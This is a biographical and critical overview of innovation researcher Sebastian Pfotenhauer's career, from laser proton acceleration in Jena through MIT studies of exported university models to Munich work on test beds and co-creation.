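# Sebastian Pfotenhauer: career and work in innovation research

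## From laser physics in Jena to technology policy at MIT, 1999–2010

Sebastian Pfotenhauer is a German innovation researcher who holds the Carl von Linde Professorship of Innovation Research at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). He works in science and technology studies (STS), the social science of how science, technology and society shape one another. Much of his writing concerns innovation policy, or what governments do to bring about and steer new technologies, firms and practices. He came to these subjects from experimental physics, and his first publications are about proton beams.

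### Physics and philosophy, 1999–2006

Pfotenhauer's doctoral dissertation, *Generation of monoenergetic ion beams with a laser accelerator* (2009), includes a curriculum vitae that covers his studies. He enrolled at the Friedrich Schiller University in Jena in 1999 and studied physics and philosophy. In 2002–03 he spent a year on a transatlantic exchange programme at the University of Toronto, where he joined a research group on laser oncology, the use of lasers against cancer. In 2004 he was a visiting student at Indiana University Bloomington with Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and worked on cognition and creativity in scientific thinking.

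Pfotenhauer received his physics diploma, then the standard first degree in German physics, with distinction in 2006. He wrote his diploma thesis under Roland Sauerbrey at Jena's Institute of Optics and Quantum Electronics, and philosophy was his minor subject in the final examinations. He continued with philosophy during his doctorate at the same institute under Malte Kaluza. He taught seminars on philosophical problems of physics and on modern optics, and natural philosophy was one of the subjects of his oral doctoral examination.

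### The doctoral experiment

Cyclotrons and synchrotrons, the machines that normally supply fast protons, measure several metres across. A very short and intense laser pulse can accelerate protons over a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), so physicists hoped to build compact accelerators with lasers. The obstacle was that protons left the laser target with energies ranging from low values up to a few million electronvolts (MeV, the usual unit of particle energy), while most of the intended uses require a "monoenergetic" beam, in which all the particles have nearly the same energy. Other groups had produced such beams of electrons in 2004. Pfotenhauer aimed to produce them with protons and heavier ions at the target itself, without magnets further along to pick out the wanted particles.

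The Jena laser delivered about 0.8 joules to the target in a pulse of 80 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). A curved mirror focused the pulse on the front of a titanium foil five micrometres thick. The focused light is intense enough to tear electrons off the atoms and turn the surface into a plasma, a gas of free electrons and ions. The laser then drives electrons through the foil and out at the back. This leaves the foil with a positive charge, which holds most of these electrons close behind it in a thin sheath.

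The electric field between the sheath and the foil is now several trillion volts per metre. It ionises whatever lies on the back surface, mainly a film of water and oil residue, and accelerates the ions away from the foil. Protons, or hydrogen nuclei, gain speed fastest because they have the most charge for their mass. Physicists call this target normal sheath acceleration.

On a plain foil, a proton's final energy depends on where it started. The field is strongest in the middle of the sheath and weaker towards the edge, but the film covers the whole surface and gives off protons from an area at least 200 micrometres wide. Protons that start deeper in the film are also exposed to a weaker field, because the ones in front screen it. Timur Esirkepov and Sergei Bulanov had proposed confining the hydrogen to one small dot in the centre, where the field is nearly uniform, so that the protons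 would all gain nearly the same energy.

To make such dots, the Jena group spread a layer of acrylic polymer 0.2 micrometres thick on the back of the foil and used a second laser to cut it into squares of 20 by 20 micrometres. The choice of polymer turned out to matter because it contains carbon as well as hydrogen. The light protons move ahead of the heavier carbon ions. The field gives them another push at the front edge of the carbon cloud and drops to almost nothing beyond it, so the protons collect there in a bunch. Simulations by Alex Robinson and Paul Gibbon showed that this separation of charges keeps the protons' energies close together even when the dot is too thick for the original proposal to work.

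Two practical problems took up much of the effort. The first was alignment, because the laser had to hit the front of the foil exactly opposite a dot visible only from the back. The group burned a small hole with a weakened pulse, watched it from behind through a microscope, marked its position on a screen and moved each dot to the mark. This aligned the dots to within five micrometres. The second problem was the film of residue around the dot, which also gave off protons and broadened the spectrum. Pfotenhauer removed it with pulses from a green laser, the last about five milliseconds before the main shot. When the gap was five seconds instead, the film grew back and the broad spectrum returned.

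He summarized the results as proton beams with an energy spread of about 8% at up to 3 MeV, containing about a billion protons, with narrow spectra in up to about 80% of shots. These are best values, and no single shot in the dissertation combines them. Of the two shots it documents in detail, one peaked at 1.7 MeV with a spread of 15% and contained some 410 million protons. The other peaked at 2.5 MeV with a spread of 8% but contained only about 70 million. Spreads of 10% to 20% were typical. The proton counts are partly estimates, because the detector captured only a small part of the beam and Pfotenhauer scaled the number up using an emission angle from a simulation. The 80% figure is better supported, since it held over hundreds of consecutive shots under the best cleaning conditions.

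With so many usable shots he could ask how the proton energy grows with the laser energy. Simulated results lay on a straight line,

E(peak) = 0.56 × E(laser) + 0.87,

with the proton energy in MeV and the laser energy in joules. The measured values ran parallel to it, about 0.32 MeV higher. He presented this as the first scaling law specifically for monoenergetic proton beams, and it had a sobering side. A widely used model for ordinary, broad spectra predicted a rise about eight times as steep, so anyone who relied on that model would expect too much of larger lasers. The measurements themselves covered only the range from 0.5 to 0.8 joules. Beyond that the line depended on one simulation at 15 joules.

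### The *Nature* paper

The group first got the scheme to work in 2005, before Pfotenhauer had his diploma. *Laser-plasma acceleration of quasi-monoenergetic protons from microstructured targets* (Schwoerer, Pfotenhauer, Jäckel and colleagues, 2006) reported the result in *Nature*, with Pfotenhauer second of nine authors. Schwoerer and colleagues called it a proof of principle, which was fair given how rough the early beams were. *Quasi monoenergetic proton beams from a laser plasma accelerator*, a conference paper by Amthor, Pfotenhauer and colleagues on the same type of target, gave a peak at 1.2 MeV with a spread of 25%. By 2008 the beams were clearly better. *Spectral shaping of laser generated proton beams*, by Pfotenhauer, Jäckel and colleagues, with Pfotenhauer now first author, reported energies above 2 MeV with a spread below 10%. He and two Jena colleagues, Oliver Jäckel and Jens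 Polz, also applied for a patent on a method of accelerating ions.

The Technical University of Munich's profile page *Prof. Dr. Sebastian Pfotenhauer* names *Nature* among the journals that have published his work, alongside *Research Policy* and *Social Studies of Science*, but does not identify the article. It is almost certainly the 2006 laser physics paper by Schwoerer and colleagues, not a work of innovation research. That paper is the only *Nature* article in the dissertation's publication list, and the long list of social-science papers on the profile page includes none from *Nature*. TUM's research portal also lists the 2006 paper, with 750 citations in the Scopus database.

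### What he expected for medicine

Cancer treatment was the application that drew the most attention. In *Laser creates quasi-monoenergetic proton beam*, a trade-press article on the *Nature* paper, Brinkmann reported the hope that within a few years table-top lasers would produce protons of more than 100 MeV, enough for tumour therapy. Protons suit this use because they release most of their energy at the end of their path, inside the tumour, whereas X-rays deposit most of theirs near the skin. But a proton needs about 220 MeV to reach 30 centimetres into the body. The Jena protons had only 3 MeV, and even a 10 MeV proton travels little more than a millimetre into tissue.

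Pfotenhauer bridged that gap with a simulation by Esirkepov, who had calculated what POLARIS, a far more powerful laser then under construction in Jena, would do to a smaller dot. It would produce protons of 173 MeV with a spread of about 1%, which would travel some 20 centimetres in water. Pfotenhauer used these results to work out a treatment. One shot would deliver about 0.2 gray (the unit of radiation dose) to a cube of tissue two centimetres wide. A daily session normally gives 2 gray, so it would need ten shots, which would take less than two minutes at one shot every ten seconds.

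He was arguing against a sceptical 2007 assessment by Linz and Alonso, who had written that laser accelerators lacked sufficient energy, reliability, and precise control of the dose. Pfotenhauer accepted most of these criticisms but thought their view was too static. Available laser power had grown by almost seven orders of magnitude in twenty years, and he regarded the remaining problems as engineering problems rather than physical limits. He also argued that lasers could reduce costs. The new proton and carbon centre in Heidelberg needed a 600-tonne rotating structure to aim its beam at the patient. If the protons came from a foil placed next to the patient, mirrors could steer the laser light instead. He thought clinical tests might begin in seven to ten years, between about 2016 and 2019, and conceded that until then lasers would not compete with conventional machines in most respects.

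The 173 MeV figure is the weak point, because his own straight line gives only about 85 MeV for a laser of that energy. He noted that the simulation departs from the line and attributed this to different conditions at very high intensities. He may well be right, but the medical forecast still depended on a beam nobody had yet produced.

### Two degrees at once

Pfotenhauer began a master's degree in Technology and Policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2008, while still working on his doctorate. He signed the dissertation's declaration of authorship in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that November. He took his last oral examination on 26 January 2009 and publicly defended the dissertation on 29 January. Jena awarded him the degree of Dr. rer. nat. (doctor of natural sciences) *summa cum laude*. MIT awarded him the S.M. (Master of Science) in June 2010.

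His doctorate is in physics from Jena, and the title page of his MIT thesis lists it as an earlier degree. He has no doctorate from MIT, although the dates overlap and he later did postdoctoral work there.

The ERP Fellowship, a full scholarship from the German economics ministry and the German National Academic Foundation, paid for the two years, during which he was also a research assistant in the MIT Portugal Program. In the summer of 2009 he spent two months working on education and innovation at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based body that compares the policies of richer countries. He gave no reason for leaving physics in his curriculum vitae or in the acknowledgements of either thesis.

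### The master's thesis

In *Integrative University Collaborations as an Innovation Strategy for Catching-Up Countries*, Pfotenhauer (2010) examined a partnership that the Portuguese government and MIT had started in 2006. It had a budget of about 65 million euros over five years and was meant to turn engineering education and research in Portugal towards innovation and the needs of industry. "Catching-up countries" are those trying to close lasting gaps in both education and technology. Pfotenhauer treated the partnership as something close to an experiment, since it brought an American approach into a few departments while the rest of each university carried on as before.

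For comparison, he surveyed 56 students in the programme and 253 outside it, and interviewed 19 professors from both groups. He judged that the programme had built strong graduate courses and brought together researchers who had previously competed with or ignored one another. Foreign students made up 36% of the 2009 intake, up from almost none in 2006. Links with industry, where expectations were highest, lagged behind. Professors described many of the company partnerships as "pro forma" and complained that the programme in effect asked them to work for industry for free. He recommended that Portugal renew the programme.

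The favourable verdict calls for caution. The programme's own leadership had initiated the assessment, and Daniel Roos, who supervised the thesis, was the programme's director at MIT. Pfotenhauer had designed the survey to be repeated every year to track how the two groups of students diverged, but he had time for only one round. He admitted that 19 interviews were too few to represent the whole programme. The criticism of the industry links is more persuasive because it came from inside the programme.

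His boldest claim was that other countries could adopt the scheme. He argued that graduate courses of this kind, research networks and ties to industry already existed elsewhere, so each could be transferred, provided a country took on all of them together. He named eight candidates, including Greece, Hungary, Spain and Chile. But if the combination is what matters, evidence that the separate parts work elsewhere does not show that the combination would, and Pfotenhauer himself called the exercise speculative.

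In a postscript, he asked how far the results depended on conditions specific to Portugal. Universities there had served a narrow elite under the dictatorship, and professors outside the programme suspected that it was a new privilege for the few. Many also held an older German ideal of the university as protected from economic demands, which conflicted with MIT's entrepreneurial model. Pfotenhauer took these objections seriously. He thought that Portugal needed much more open debate about them for the reforms to last, and that any country importing such a programme would have to take its own history into account.

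## Studying the export of the MIT model at MIT and Harvard, from 2010

After his master's degree, Pfotenhauer stayed at MIT and continued his thesis research on what a country gets when it pays MIT to help make it more innovative. This work concerned the MIT model, the university's way of combining research, teaching and entrepreneurship, which other countries treat as a template. In his thesis, he had presented the Portuguese partnership as something other countries could adopt. Over the next seven years, he compared it with similar partnerships elsewhere and came to doubt that there was a single model to adopt.

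### Posts and policy work

From 2010 to 2013 Pfotenhauer held the Leading Technology Policy Fellowship in MIT's Technology and Policy Program, according to the Technical University of Munich. He was also a research scientist and lecturer there, and a fellow in Sheila Jasanoff's Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard. The Harvard program's profile, *Sebastian Pfotenhauer*, confirms these two posts, but neither university gives dates for them. His publications narrow the period a little. He was writing with Jasanoff by spring 2012, and an article published online in December 2015 lists addresses for him at both MIT and Munich. The US National Science Foundation funded much of the research through two grants. He co-led the MIT grant, on international innovation partnerships, from 2013 to 2016 and was a collaborator on the Harvard grant from 2015 to 2017.

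He did policy work in the same years. With Jasanoff and two others he published "Learning from Fukushima" (2012), a magazine article on the Japanese nuclear accident. He and Daniel Roos, his thesis supervisor, led the writing of an expert panel's report on Alberta's innovation system (2013) for the Canadian province's government. He also co-wrote OECD reports on quality in cross-border higher education (2012 and 2015) and on measuring innovation in education (2014).

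### The MIT Portugal Program

In 2006, before the Portuguese partnership began, Roos led MIT's assessment of whether to collaborate with Portugal and in which fields (MIT 2006). He then directed the programme at MIT, and Dava Newman, a professor of astronautics, directed it later. The programme's *People* page lists both among its former directors. Newman had accepted Pfotenhauer's thesis in 2010 as head of the Technology and Policy Program. Portugal's public research funder, the Fundação para a Ciência e a Tecnologia, paid for the partnership. MIT (2020) reported that the second phase ended in June 2019 and that a successor was due to run through 2030.

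The partners set up four doctoral and three executive master's programmes in energy, transport, bioengineering and manufacturing. Several Portuguese universities awarded the degrees jointly, which was new in the country, and some students travelled between universities for two-week modules. Research projects had to include at least two Portuguese universities and a partner from industry. Some fields, such as transport, were already strong in Portugal, while others, such as stem cell research, hardly existed there. In the Azores, researchers tried out energy and transport systems at the scale of an island, a kind of trial that Pfotenhauer later studied in its own right. Attempts to turn the programme into a permanent national graduate school failed repeatedly.

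### Four partnerships with one university

*Architecting complex international science, technology and innovation partnerships (CISTIPs)* (2016) compares Portugal with three other places that had hired MIT. Pfotenhauer wrote it with Danielle Wood, who had studied how countries build their first satellites with foreign help, and with Roos and Newman. They drew on contracts, internal strategy documents and more than 100 interviews from 2010 to 2014, most of which Pfotenhauer conducted.

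| Partner | Years | Funding | What the partners built |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (Cambridge) | 2000–2007 | £68 million | A joint institute of two universities of equal standing |
| Portugal | from 2006 | €79 million | A network of universities with shared graduate programmes |
| Abu Dhabi (Masdar Institute) | from 2006 | about $85 million | The country's first graduate research university |
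| Singapore | from 1999 | several hundred million | Distance teaching, then a research centre, then a new university |

To compare such different arrangements, the group borrowed an engineering method called system architecture, which separates what a part of a system is for (its function) from the part itself (its form). All four governments wanted people trained for innovation, but the form was mainly master's courses in Cambridge, doctoral programmes in Portugal and an entire university in Abu Dhabi. The group sorted every activity into a grid with four purposes (education, research, innovation and institution-building) and four levels, from exchanging people to running whole organisations.

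Abu Dhabi comes closest to a straightforward export. In 2006 the emirate planned to reduce its dependence on oil and gas and build a low-carbon, knowledge-based economy, but it had no research infrastructure for this. MIT professors wrote the research agenda and modelled the degree programmes closely on their own. They also advertised the first academic posts under MIT's name and temporarily filled several senior positions. Even so, the local partners wanted every engineering degree tailored to energy and sustainability.

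MIT had its own reasons to take part. Its researchers gained access to field sites and good students, and the university received tens to hundreds of millions in research funding. Its staff could also try things that were difficult to do at MIT. The undergraduate curriculum in Singapore, for example, came out of an internal review of MIT's teaching, whose proposals MIT had never put into practice.

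Pfotenhauer and colleagues found the same few parts in all four places, combined differently in each. They concluded that the cases contradict the idea of a single "MIT model" that a passive recipient takes over. They also found that politics and personal experience usually shaped these programmes, with little overview of the alternatives, so they turned their grid into a checklist of design options for governments planning a partnership. The checklist shows that they kept some of the confidence of the 2010 thesis, since they still treated the parts as portable, though no longer the model as a whole.

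They did not judge whether any of the partnerships had succeeded, because most were still running. They also cited possible conflicts of interest, since all four had been affiliated with MIT and three had been involved in some of the partnerships.

### Measuring the effect in Portugal

Pfotenhauer did assess results in a study with Mac Hird, a researcher at MIT. Hird and Pfotenhauer (2016), in *How complex international partnerships shape domestic research clusters*, compared 234 researchers in the Portuguese programme with 120 from the same university departments who had not taken part. They collected everything these people had published and used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time:

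effect = (participants after − participants before) − (others after − others before)

The second bracket removes changes common to both groups, such as a general rise in publishing. The remainder is the programme's effect, provided the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel. Hird and Pfotenhauer found that the groups had developed in parallel before 2007.

However, participants had already been publishing more than the others before joining, with an average of 1.35 articles a year against 0.77. The paper therefore repeats the calculation with two kinds of matching. Propensity score matching pairs people who had a similar estimated chance of joining, based on their field and publication record. Coarsened exact matching sorts people into broad classes on each of those traits and compares only those in the same class. This second method is stricter and discards most of the participants.

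| Comparison | Participants / others | Extra articles per year | Extra new Portuguese co-authors, 2007–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full groups | 234 / 120 | 0.43 (13%) | 11.4 (53%) |
| Propensity score matching | 213 / 74 | 1.26 (31%) | 21.8 (93%) |
| Coarsened exact matching | 57 / 61 | 0.70 (27%) | 17.1 (103%) |

Participants' articles also appeared in more prominent journals and received more citations. In bioengineering and energy, participants moved into new research areas while their colleagues outside the programme did not. Most collaborative links between Portuguese universities rose to two or three standard deviations above those of the comparison group, while links with MIT rose by only about one. The government had wanted this outcome, and one senior official had described MIT's role as "a kind of glue" for universities that had long kept apart.

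All three comparisons showed changes in the same direction, so the programme probably did change how its members worked, but the reason is less clear. Hird and Pfotenhauer acknowledged that people who already wanted to change direction may have been more likely to apply, and matching on past publications cannot rule that out. The rules also required at least two Portuguese universities in each project, so some of the new co-authorship was a condition of funding. Portugal might have achieved much of the change by funding joint projects without MIT, but the study has no comparison group to test this. Hird and Pfotenhauer disclosed that the programme's leaders had brought them in as "embedded" researchers and paid part of Hird's funding.

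### "Panacea or Diagnosis?"

By now Pfotenhauer had evidence that the Portuguese programme had worked at least in part, and that no other partner had built anything like it. *Panacea or Diagnosis?* (Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff, 2017) took up the second finding. It started from the familiar puzzle of why policies that succeed in one country often fail or do harm in another, when innovation supposedly works the same way everywhere. Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff asked what each country had wanted innovation for, whereas the usual question is how well the second country carried out the policy.

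Their main concept was the sociotechnical imaginary, a collectively held vision of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about. Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim had introduced it in 2009 to explain why technologies such as nuclear power developed so differently from country to country. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, distinguishes an imaginary from a policy agenda, which is more explicit and more tied to one issue, and from a master narrative, which looks more to the past. Later definitions, such as the one in *Envisioning grassroots science*, a comparison of do-it-yourself biology in Canada, Britain and Germany, require an imaginary to be "institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed". This means researchers should be able to find the vision in institutions and public conduct, not only in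 one person's hopes for the future.

Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff put their argument in medical terms. They argue that policymakers treat innovation as a cure for every social ill, but that each country first diagnoses its own problem and then prescribes a version of the MIT model to treat it, to which the country may react badly. Their 2016 comparison of the United Kingdom, Portugal and Singapore uses interviews and documents to show how this happened in each country.

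British officials thought their universities did excellent science but were poor at making money from it. They wanted MIT to help turn Cambridge into an entrepreneurial university whose example would spread to the rest of the country. But it was politically impossible to present an American university as the teacher of an 800-year-old British one. The government therefore insisted on a partnership of equals, even though the more engineering-minded Imperial College might have suited MIT better. This arrangement limited what the partners could do. They added six master's degrees, a student exchange and joint research, including a project with Boeing and Rolls-Royce on a quieter aircraft, but Cambridge would not let the partnership change its doctoral programmes. A Cambridge faculty member told Pfotenhauer and colleagues that staff "spent a lot of time fighting with senior people in departments".

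The Portuguese view was that the country had good researchers, but they were scattered too thinly to count internationally. Portugal had come out of a dictatorship in 1974 with a strong dislike of elites, and later governments spread research money evenly. Choosing one university as MIT's partner was politically impossible, and none was large enough anyway, so the government enlisted several and used MIT's prestige to make them cooperate. Because many people agreed that Portugal was behind and needed outside help to catch up, it was possible to rebuild doctoral education, which Cambridge had protected from change.

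Singapore turned to MIT three times, each time to address what it saw as a different weakness. In 1999 the government wanted more highly trained engineers, and MIT taught graduate courses largely by video. In 2007 the government wanted stronger research, so it paid MIT professors to bring their laboratories to Singapore and spend at least one year in five there. By 2010 Singapore's leaders had concluded that the country lacked creativity, and they worked with MIT to found a university of technology and design that would deliberately differ from their own large technical universities. Singapore was already used to borrowing institutional ideas from Switzerland, Israel and elsewhere. Its leaders believed a small state with few resources needed openness to the world to survive, and MIT met little of the resistance it had faced in Cambridge.

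Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff concluded that there is no sound, universal model of innovation that some countries apply well and others badly. This directly contradicts the premise of "best-practice transfer", the policy of copying whatever has worked for a successful innovator. They argued that success depends more on how clearly a society works out what it wants from innovation and how well its strategy fits those aims.

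### What three cases can show

The comparison is well suited to testing the first half of that conclusion. All three governments dealt with the same university at around the same time, so differences in the supplier cannot easily explain why the results differed so much. The evidence for the second half is much weaker. Showing that tailored strategies succeed more often would require a measure of success across the three countries, which the 2016 comparison deliberately avoided. Hird and Pfotenhauer's figures cover only Portugal.

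Simpler explanations also account for part of the pattern. The Portuguese programme concentrated on start-ups because the country had few technology-intensive companies to work with, which explains the choice without an imaginary. The reasoning can also become circular if scholars infer a country's vision from the programme it built and then use that vision to explain the programme. The British case avoids this best, because ministers had complained about universities' weak commercial sense in policy papers separate from the partnership, and because the insistence on equal standing overrode practical considerations.

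The article covers three partnerships, one fewer than a 2015 workshop talk by Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff. Pfotenhauer wrote separately about the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi, where MIT professors wrote the courses and hired the staff. Including it in the article would have helped, because a defender of best-practice transfer would look there first.

His closeness to MIT gave him access to confidential documents and to people who had worked in several of the partnerships. But two former directors of the Portuguese programme were his co-authors, and one of them had supervised his thesis. The 2017 argument undermines the idea that MIT has a proven recipe to sell, but it attributes success and failure mostly to causes in the receiving countries. This work gives too little attention to whether MIT promised or charged too much.

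Later writers have mostly taken the work as criticism of innovation policy. In *Does America Need More Innovators?*, Wisnioski, Hintz and Kleine (2019) divided their contributors into champions, critics and reformers, and placed Pfotenhauer's chapter on the MIT model in three start-up universities among the critics. The best outside support comes from Fisher, who followed the founding of the Singapore university over ten years and found that people there ended up adapting the practices MIT had tried to export. By 2023 Pfotenhauer described himself as cautiously optimistic that mainstream innovation circles had begun to accept the need to fit innovation to local conditions.

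### Traveling Imaginaries of Innovation

The Harvard project extended the question beyond MIT. In its research proposal, *Traveling Imaginaries of Innovation*, Jasanoff's team described a "practice turn" in innovation policy. Scholars had used the word innovation to explain economic growth after the fact, but officials and consultants now used it for something they could bring about by copying standard practices.

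The team planned to follow three such practices for three years. The first, the MIT model, relies on a strong university to start regional growth. The second, the Silicon Valley model, relies on a cluster of venture capital, start-ups and willingness to take risks. The third was public engagement, which means consulting citizens about a new technology before it spreads. This was a bold choice, because scholars in Jasanoff's own field had done much to promote it. The team proposed to treat public engagement as one more export product, and noted the complaint that officials use consultations to prevent unruly debate.

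The four places were Boston, Cambridge in England, Bangalore and Karlsruhe. Boston is the MIT model's home, and Cambridge had tried all three models. In Bangalore, known as India's Silicon Valley, the team could see what happens to imported models amid deep poverty. In Karlsruhe, a German university had merged with a national research centre to form an "institute of technology" without MIT's help, so the team could see what the name alone brought with it.

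In 2017, Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff published a handbook chapter on travelling imaginaries and the practice turn. By then he was working in Munich, where he later asked the same questions about innovation in Bavaria.

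## Innovation research in Munich: test beds, co-creation and scaling

Pfotenhauer had joined TUM by the end of 2015, while the last of his American research grants was still running. His work on the MIT model had shown that governments buy similar packages for very different reasons. In Munich he studied what these governments had in common. They expected innovation to solve their problems, and they often tested solutions on a small part of society before spreading them.

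### Posts and research group

An older profile from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) lists Pfotenhauer as an assistant professor of innovation research. His group worked at both the School of Management and the Munich Center for Technology in Society, then the university's centre for STS. By 2021, when the university alliance EuroTech Universities interviewed him, he was Carl von Linde Associate Professor and co-director of the centre. TUM was then setting up a School of Social Sciences and Technology and an STS department to succeed the centre. Pfotenhauer became the department's founding head and still held that post in 2024. TUM now lists him as deputy head.

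In his group, Innovation, Society and Public Policy, Alexander Wentland studied test beds and regional innovation, and Joakim Juhl worked on the deficit model of innovation. Carlos Cuevas Garcia wrote about robots in Barcelona's sewers, Nina Frahm about responsible innovation at the OECD, and Cindy Rentrop about how regions manage long transitions. Other projects dealt with the future of the car and with public involvement in indoor vertical farming.

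One project studied how five German city regions reinvent themselves through innovation without losing their local identity. In a related article on Bavaria (2023), Pfotenhauer, Wentland and Ruge examined how regional narratives shape the direction of innovation, and described a "conservative" form of innovation there.

### Innovation as the missing ingredient

In "Panacea or Diagnosis?", Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff found that each country had diagnosed its own weakness before it turned to MIT. In the 2016 conference paper "A Solution Looking for a Problem?", Pfotenhauer, Aarden and Juhl examined the diagnoses themselves and found that policymakers increasingly recast social problems as a shortage of innovation. Pfotenhauer, Juhl and Aarden developed this finding into a theory in "Challenging the 'deficit model' of innovation" (2019).

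They took the name from an older debate about the public understanding of science. Scientists and officials had often blamed public resistance to a technology on ignorance and recommended more information. STS researchers called this the deficit model and objected that well-informed people may still distrust the institutions in charge or weigh the risks differently, and that treating critics as merely uninformed gives others a reason not to listen to them. In the newer version, the assumed deficit is in innovation instead of knowledge. Institutions, science or citizens are considered not innovative enough, and the proposed solution is to make them more innovative.

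Pfotenhauer, Juhl and Aarden divided this way of thinking into five parts: the diagnosis, the remedy, the role of experts, the social order it implies and the measure of success. They applied this scheme to national innovation strategies in Luxembourg, Singapore and Denmark. For Singapore's design university, the diagnosis was a lack of creativity, the remedy was the university itself and the expert was MIT. Such a plan implies that good citizens are inventive, and the obvious measure of its success is the number of inventions and new companies. People who think universities have other purposes have little say at any stage.

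In the article, Pfotenhauer, Juhl and Aarden worried mainly that if every problem is treated as a lack of innovation, governments consider fewer remedies, values that do not serve innovation lose ground, and innovation experts make decisions about society that voters never discussed. They warned that the earlier deficit model had led to public conflict and that this one could do the same.

The parallel describes well how governments argue, but it is a weaker test of whether they are wrong. Surveys could check whether better-informed people were more favourable to science, but a national strategy paper cannot show whether more innovation would have solved the problem. Sometimes a missing technology really is the obstacle, as with a disease that has no treatment. The article proposes opening the diagnosis itself to democratic debate, which seems right but gives a minister no way to recognise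 a false diagnosis. Innovation policy researchers have since raised doubts about innovation as a cure too. In *Great expectations*, Laatsit, Grillitsch and Fünfschilling (2025) argued that innovation policy has only a limited ability to address societal challenges.

Scholars in innovation studies, a more economic field that usually treats innovation as desirable, have a broader complaint about STS. They accuse it of taking apart the idea of innovation and dismissing its benefits, which leaves policymakers little to act on. Pfotenhauer (2023), in *From “More Innovation” to “Better Innovation”?*, answered that STS researchers should work with engineers and officials over long periods and help make design choices, even in places that seem hostile to them, rather than only criticize from outside. His work on test beds and co-creation is the best evidence that he meant this, because it ends in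 practical recommendations.

He also studied how old technologies end. In a 2025 article on diesel, Stefania Sardo and Pfotenhauer treated this as a continuous process and examined the politics of delaying it.

### Trying out a future society

A test bed is a bounded real-world site where people try out a new technology together with the social arrangements it needs. Living labs are similar but put more emphasis on residents and users taking part in everyday conditions, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. In *Testing future societies?* (2019), Engels, Wentland and Pfotenhauer asked what such a site tests.

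Engels and colleagues concluded that a test bed tests society as much as the technology, because it rests on somebody's idea of a desirable future. An ordinary technical trial checks whether a device works, but a street set aside for self-driving cars also changes how drivers, cyclists, police and insurers deal with one another, and it may need new rules on liability or privacy. People there use an unfinished technology as if it had already proved safe, because some questions about safety can only be answered with data from real use. The developers also decide which place and people count as a realistic sample of society.

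They studied two sites of the *Energiewende*, Germany's shift to renewable energy, over about five years.

| | EUREF campus, Berlin | Energieavantgarde Anhalt |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Former gasworks, 5.5 hectares | Rural region of more than 3,500 square kilometres |
| People | About 3,500 engineers and office workers | 380,000 inhabitants |
| Organisation | Privately owned, fenced campus | Non-profit association |
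| Interviews | 23 | 13 |

The EUREF campus combined a small smart electricity grid with charging stations, electric vehicles and a biogas plant. Because the site was privately owned, it had its own traffic rules, which favoured electric vehicles, and companies could test self-driving cars there without the usual German restrictions. But it kept changing as new tenants and buildings arrived, and many engineers found it a poor laboratory. Ministers and foreign delegations visited regularly, so researchers felt pressure to show technology they considered immature. Local residents called the campus a "landed UFO". Its combined energy and transport systems never spread to the rest of Berlin, but its owners planned to export the campus model to a second site in Essen.

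The Anhalt network, launched in 2014, aimed to have the region produce and use its own renewable energy. It invited individual citizens into its governing bodies, but few joined, and utilities, municipalities and research institutes dominated. Local members wanted small, tangible benefits for an ageing and fairly poor region, while partners from Berlin saw the project as a trial run for all of rural Germany. The locals had studied earlier model regions whose projects collapsed when the funding ended, and one recalled that "we said no, we don't want to be a model". The organisation eventually split into a project office in Berlin and a local branch.

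Engels and colleagues saw three tensions in these stories. Controlled experiments require participants not to alter the setup, while co-creation invites users and citizens to help design it. A project that has to succeed as a national showcase is hard to run as a real test, which can fail. The more closely a solution fits one place, the harder it is to use elsewhere.

They therefore recommend that organisers plan for failure, with checkpoints and a way to stop. Organisers should also seek some form of consent, as medical researchers do, and let the people on site help write the new rules. Many governments simply relax existing rules in test beds, much as they do in some regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

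The long fieldwork makes the account of internal conflicts convincing, especially since one of the researchers sat in on meetings at both sites, but two German energy projects cannot show how common such conflicts are. The definition of a test bed is also loose, because it requires one to be "spatially confined" yet includes a region with 380,000 inhabitants. The advice on consent needs the most work, since residents can hardly opt out of a test in the street outside the way a patient can refuse an experimental drug.

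### Co-creation across Europe: SCALINGS

Pfotenhauer could study these problems on a larger scale as coordinator of SCALINGS, an EU project on whether co-creation can spread from one place to another. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists a cost of €3,999,871.25, funded entirely by the EU. It dates the project from 1 May 2018 to 31 July 2021. The main text of Pfotenhauer's TUM profile gives 2018–2022, but the profile's project list also gives July 2021 as the end date, so the project almost certainly ended then.

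The team compared public procurement of innovation, co-creation facilities and living labs as ways of organising co-creation. In public procurement of innovation, a city or hospital helps develop a product that it intends to buy. Co-creation facilities are shared laboratories or workshops open to outside users. CORDIS's *Fostering innovation on a broad scale* describes a plan for robotics and urban energy in ten countries. The researchers later added autonomous driving, and their final list has eleven countries. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* lists more than 40 case studies and 231 interviews.

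SCALINGS's *Co-creating European Futures*, a roadmap for policymakers, presents the results through composite cases, which combine details from several real projects. In one, an organisation wants to develop solar panels for people who do not own their homes. It advertises a workshop in a neighbourhood of 1,000 people and hopes for 50 to 100 participants. Only 20 residents come, mostly well-educated men of retirement age, and the project carries on with them. In another, a consortium builds a robot to assess elderly patients. A geriatric physician helps define the problem, but nurses and patients only give feedback once the prototype is nearly finished.

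Funding can determine the outcome of co-creation before anyone meets. A town asks residents about everyday problems, and they complain of overflowing bins and suggest reporting them through the town's existing complaints platform. The town installs sensors instead, because its funding comes from a digitalisation programme and a local sensor company supports the project. This is a small example of the deficit model, since the residents' cheaper solution required no innovation. Elsewhere, a consortium testing autonomous vehicles in a shopping-centre car park sets up an information desk and reports the passers-by as the engaged public.

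In the fifth, more hopeful case, social scientists at a living lab for elderly care bring in local groups that would otherwise have stayed away. The wider robotics consortium then requires later labs to map their own local groups first, so it spreads a way of working and leaves the technology open. Cuevas Garcia concluded more generally, in CORDIS's *Think local, act global*, that co-creation can bring people together but can also expose power inequalities and even make them worse.

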